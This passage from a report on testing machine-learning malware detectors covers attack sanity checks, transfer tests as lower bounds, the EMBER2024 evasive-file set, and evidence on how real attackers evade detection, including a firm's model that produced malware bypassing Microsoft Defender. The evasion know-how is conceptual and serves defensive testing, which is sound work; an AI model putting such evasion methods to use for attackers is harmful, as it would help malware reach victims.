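A failed attack may also mean the tester made a mistake. Carlini and colleagues suggest several checks. The attack should work against the same model without the defence. Allowing more changes should never make it less successful, and with unlimited changes it should succeed every time. Doubling the number of attempts should make little difference, because a large improvement means the tester stopped too early. The check with unlimited changes needs an exception for monotonic classifiers, where a correct guarantee means no amount of added content will help malware evade detection.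 If an attack that only adds content succeeds against such a classifier, the tester has found a flaw in the guarantee, as happened with the padding in MalConv.

### Why a transfer test gives only a lower bound

Many published tests build evasive files against a surrogate model and then try them on the defended one. For malicious file *i*, let *tᵢ* be 1 if the version built on the surrogate evades the real detector, and 0 if it doesn't. Let *aᵢ* be 1 if any version the attacker could make would evade it. The surrogate's version is one of those versions, so *tᵢ* can never be larger than *aᵢ*, and over *N* files

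(1/*N*) Σᵢ *tᵢ* ≤ (1/*N*) Σᵢ *aᵢ*

The success rate in a transfer test is a lower bound on the success rate of the best possible attacker. If 10% of the attacks in the test succeed, the best attacker would succeed at least 10% of the time, and possibly 100%. A real attacker with a poor surrogate could still succeed less than 10% of the time.

Testing a defence with one surrogate model instead of many can make it look much stronger than it is. If Google had tested its file sorter with only one surrogate, a new random seed would have looked like a fairly good defence.

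*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns against the common mistake, also made in the game-text example, of testing a defended model with evasive files built against the undefended one. The defended model may have just as many weaknesses, but in different places.

Because a vendor owns the model, it can attack the defended version directly with full knowledge of how it works. If a thorough attack of this kind fails, attackers who know less will probably fail too. An attack made with less knowledge is a weaker test, because a better-informed attacker might succeed where it failed.

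Attacking a complete system is slower when one stage runs each file in an emulator. Ponte and colleagues ruled out query attacks on the full system for this reason, but they had 37 versions to test, and a vendor with one system could run such attacks. With 100 malicious files, up to 500 attempts per file and eight seconds per attempt, the emulation would take less than five days on one emulator, or a little over two hours on 50.

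### What EMBER2024's evasive files can measure

Adaptive tests use attacks that the vendor's own staff invent, but a vendor can also test a defence on the 6,315 malicious files in EMBER2024 that antivirus products initially missed. Joyce and colleagues included a file only if at least five unrelated products flagged it a month or more later. About half of the files are 32-bit Windows programs, and the rest include PDFs, Android apps and Linux programs.

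Another of the researchers' tests suggests that these files were hard to detect not only because they were new. Joyce and colleagues tested their classifier on 2,709 malicious files from 75 malware families that were absent from the training data. They measured its performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of alarms that are correct over all possible detection rates. The classifier scored 0.90 on the new families and 0.57 on the evasive set, with the same 303,000 harmless files in both tests. The evasive set contains more than twice as many malicious files, so the classifier should have scored higher on it if the two groups were equally hard to detect.

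A vendor can use the set to check whether a defence that stops artificial attacks also helps with malware that has fooled real products. Because the files are hard to classify, a few thousand are enough to show differences between good classifiers that would score almost the same on ordinary malware.

The set can't replace an adaptive test, because nobody built its files to beat the vendor's new defence. It has other limits too:

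- The files come from the whole collection period, September 2023 to December 2024, and most of that period overlaps with the training data. A fair test of new malware would use only evasive files from the last 12 weeks.
- Joyce and colleagues labelled a file harmless if no product flagged it even after the later scan. Malware that stayed hidden is therefore missing from the evasive set, and some of it may be among the harmless files.
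- The dataset contains feature vectors and hashes, not the files themselves. A vendor that uses other features, or wants to run the malware, has to get the files from VirusTotal.
- The newest files are now two years old, and vendors have probably trained on many of them since.

Joyce and colleagues' method may be more useful to a vendor than their files. They published their code, and a vendor could apply the method to its own traffic every month by collecting files that its product first passed and analysts later confirmed as malicious. This set would be current and reflect the product's own failures.

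### How real attackers work

Adaptive testing is expensive, and some researchers doubt that criminals use the attacks it simulates. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradient calculations or adversarial examples. They also ran the phishing detector study that NIST cites, in which attackers had made crude changes to images. Most of the other pages that confused the detector were unlike anything in its training data.

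Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose whichever working method takes the least money and effort, and guessing often takes less than building a surrogate model. Researchers usually measure an attack by the number of queries it needs, which leaves out human effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and was the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their own expertise. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences, of which three gave a cost in money and none counted people's time.

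This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Analysts can rarely tell from a finished malicious file how its author chose the changes, and an incident database contains only what someone noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues say of their thesis, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for systems that detect network intrusions. It argues that attackers can't see such a model's gradients or query it, and that the practical threat is blind changes, which require neither. The argument is weaker for antivirus products, because anyone can buy one and use its verdicts to train a surrogate model.

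The economic argument also depends on today's costs, and AI may lower them. Outflank, a security-testing firm, spent about three months and $1,500 on a model whose malware completely bypassed Microsoft Defender for Endpoint about 8% of the time, according to a 2025 Tom's Hardware report, *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*. Almost any criminal group could afford the $1,500, though three months of a specialist's time is worth far more. The 8% covers the whole product, so it doesn't show how easily the malware fooled Defender's classifiers. Security professionals ran the test, so it is evidence that criminals could do the same, but not that they were doing so. AI models have improved a great deal since, which makes the figure a poor guide to the risk in late 2026.

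As AI makes expertise easier to get, criminals may use it to make simple changes faster and in greater numbers rather than to compute gradients. A vendor should therefore test large volumes of crude changes first, since these are the most likely threat, and then run adaptive attacks to find out what a determined opponent could do. Apruzzese and colleagues see value even in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

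For each successful attack, the testers should record the evasion rate and the hours and money they spent. Repeating the test with help from current AI models would show whether attacks are getting faster or cheaper. If an attack that once took a specialist a month now takes an afternoon, the vendor needs a stronger defence, even if the current one's measured detection rate hasn't changed.
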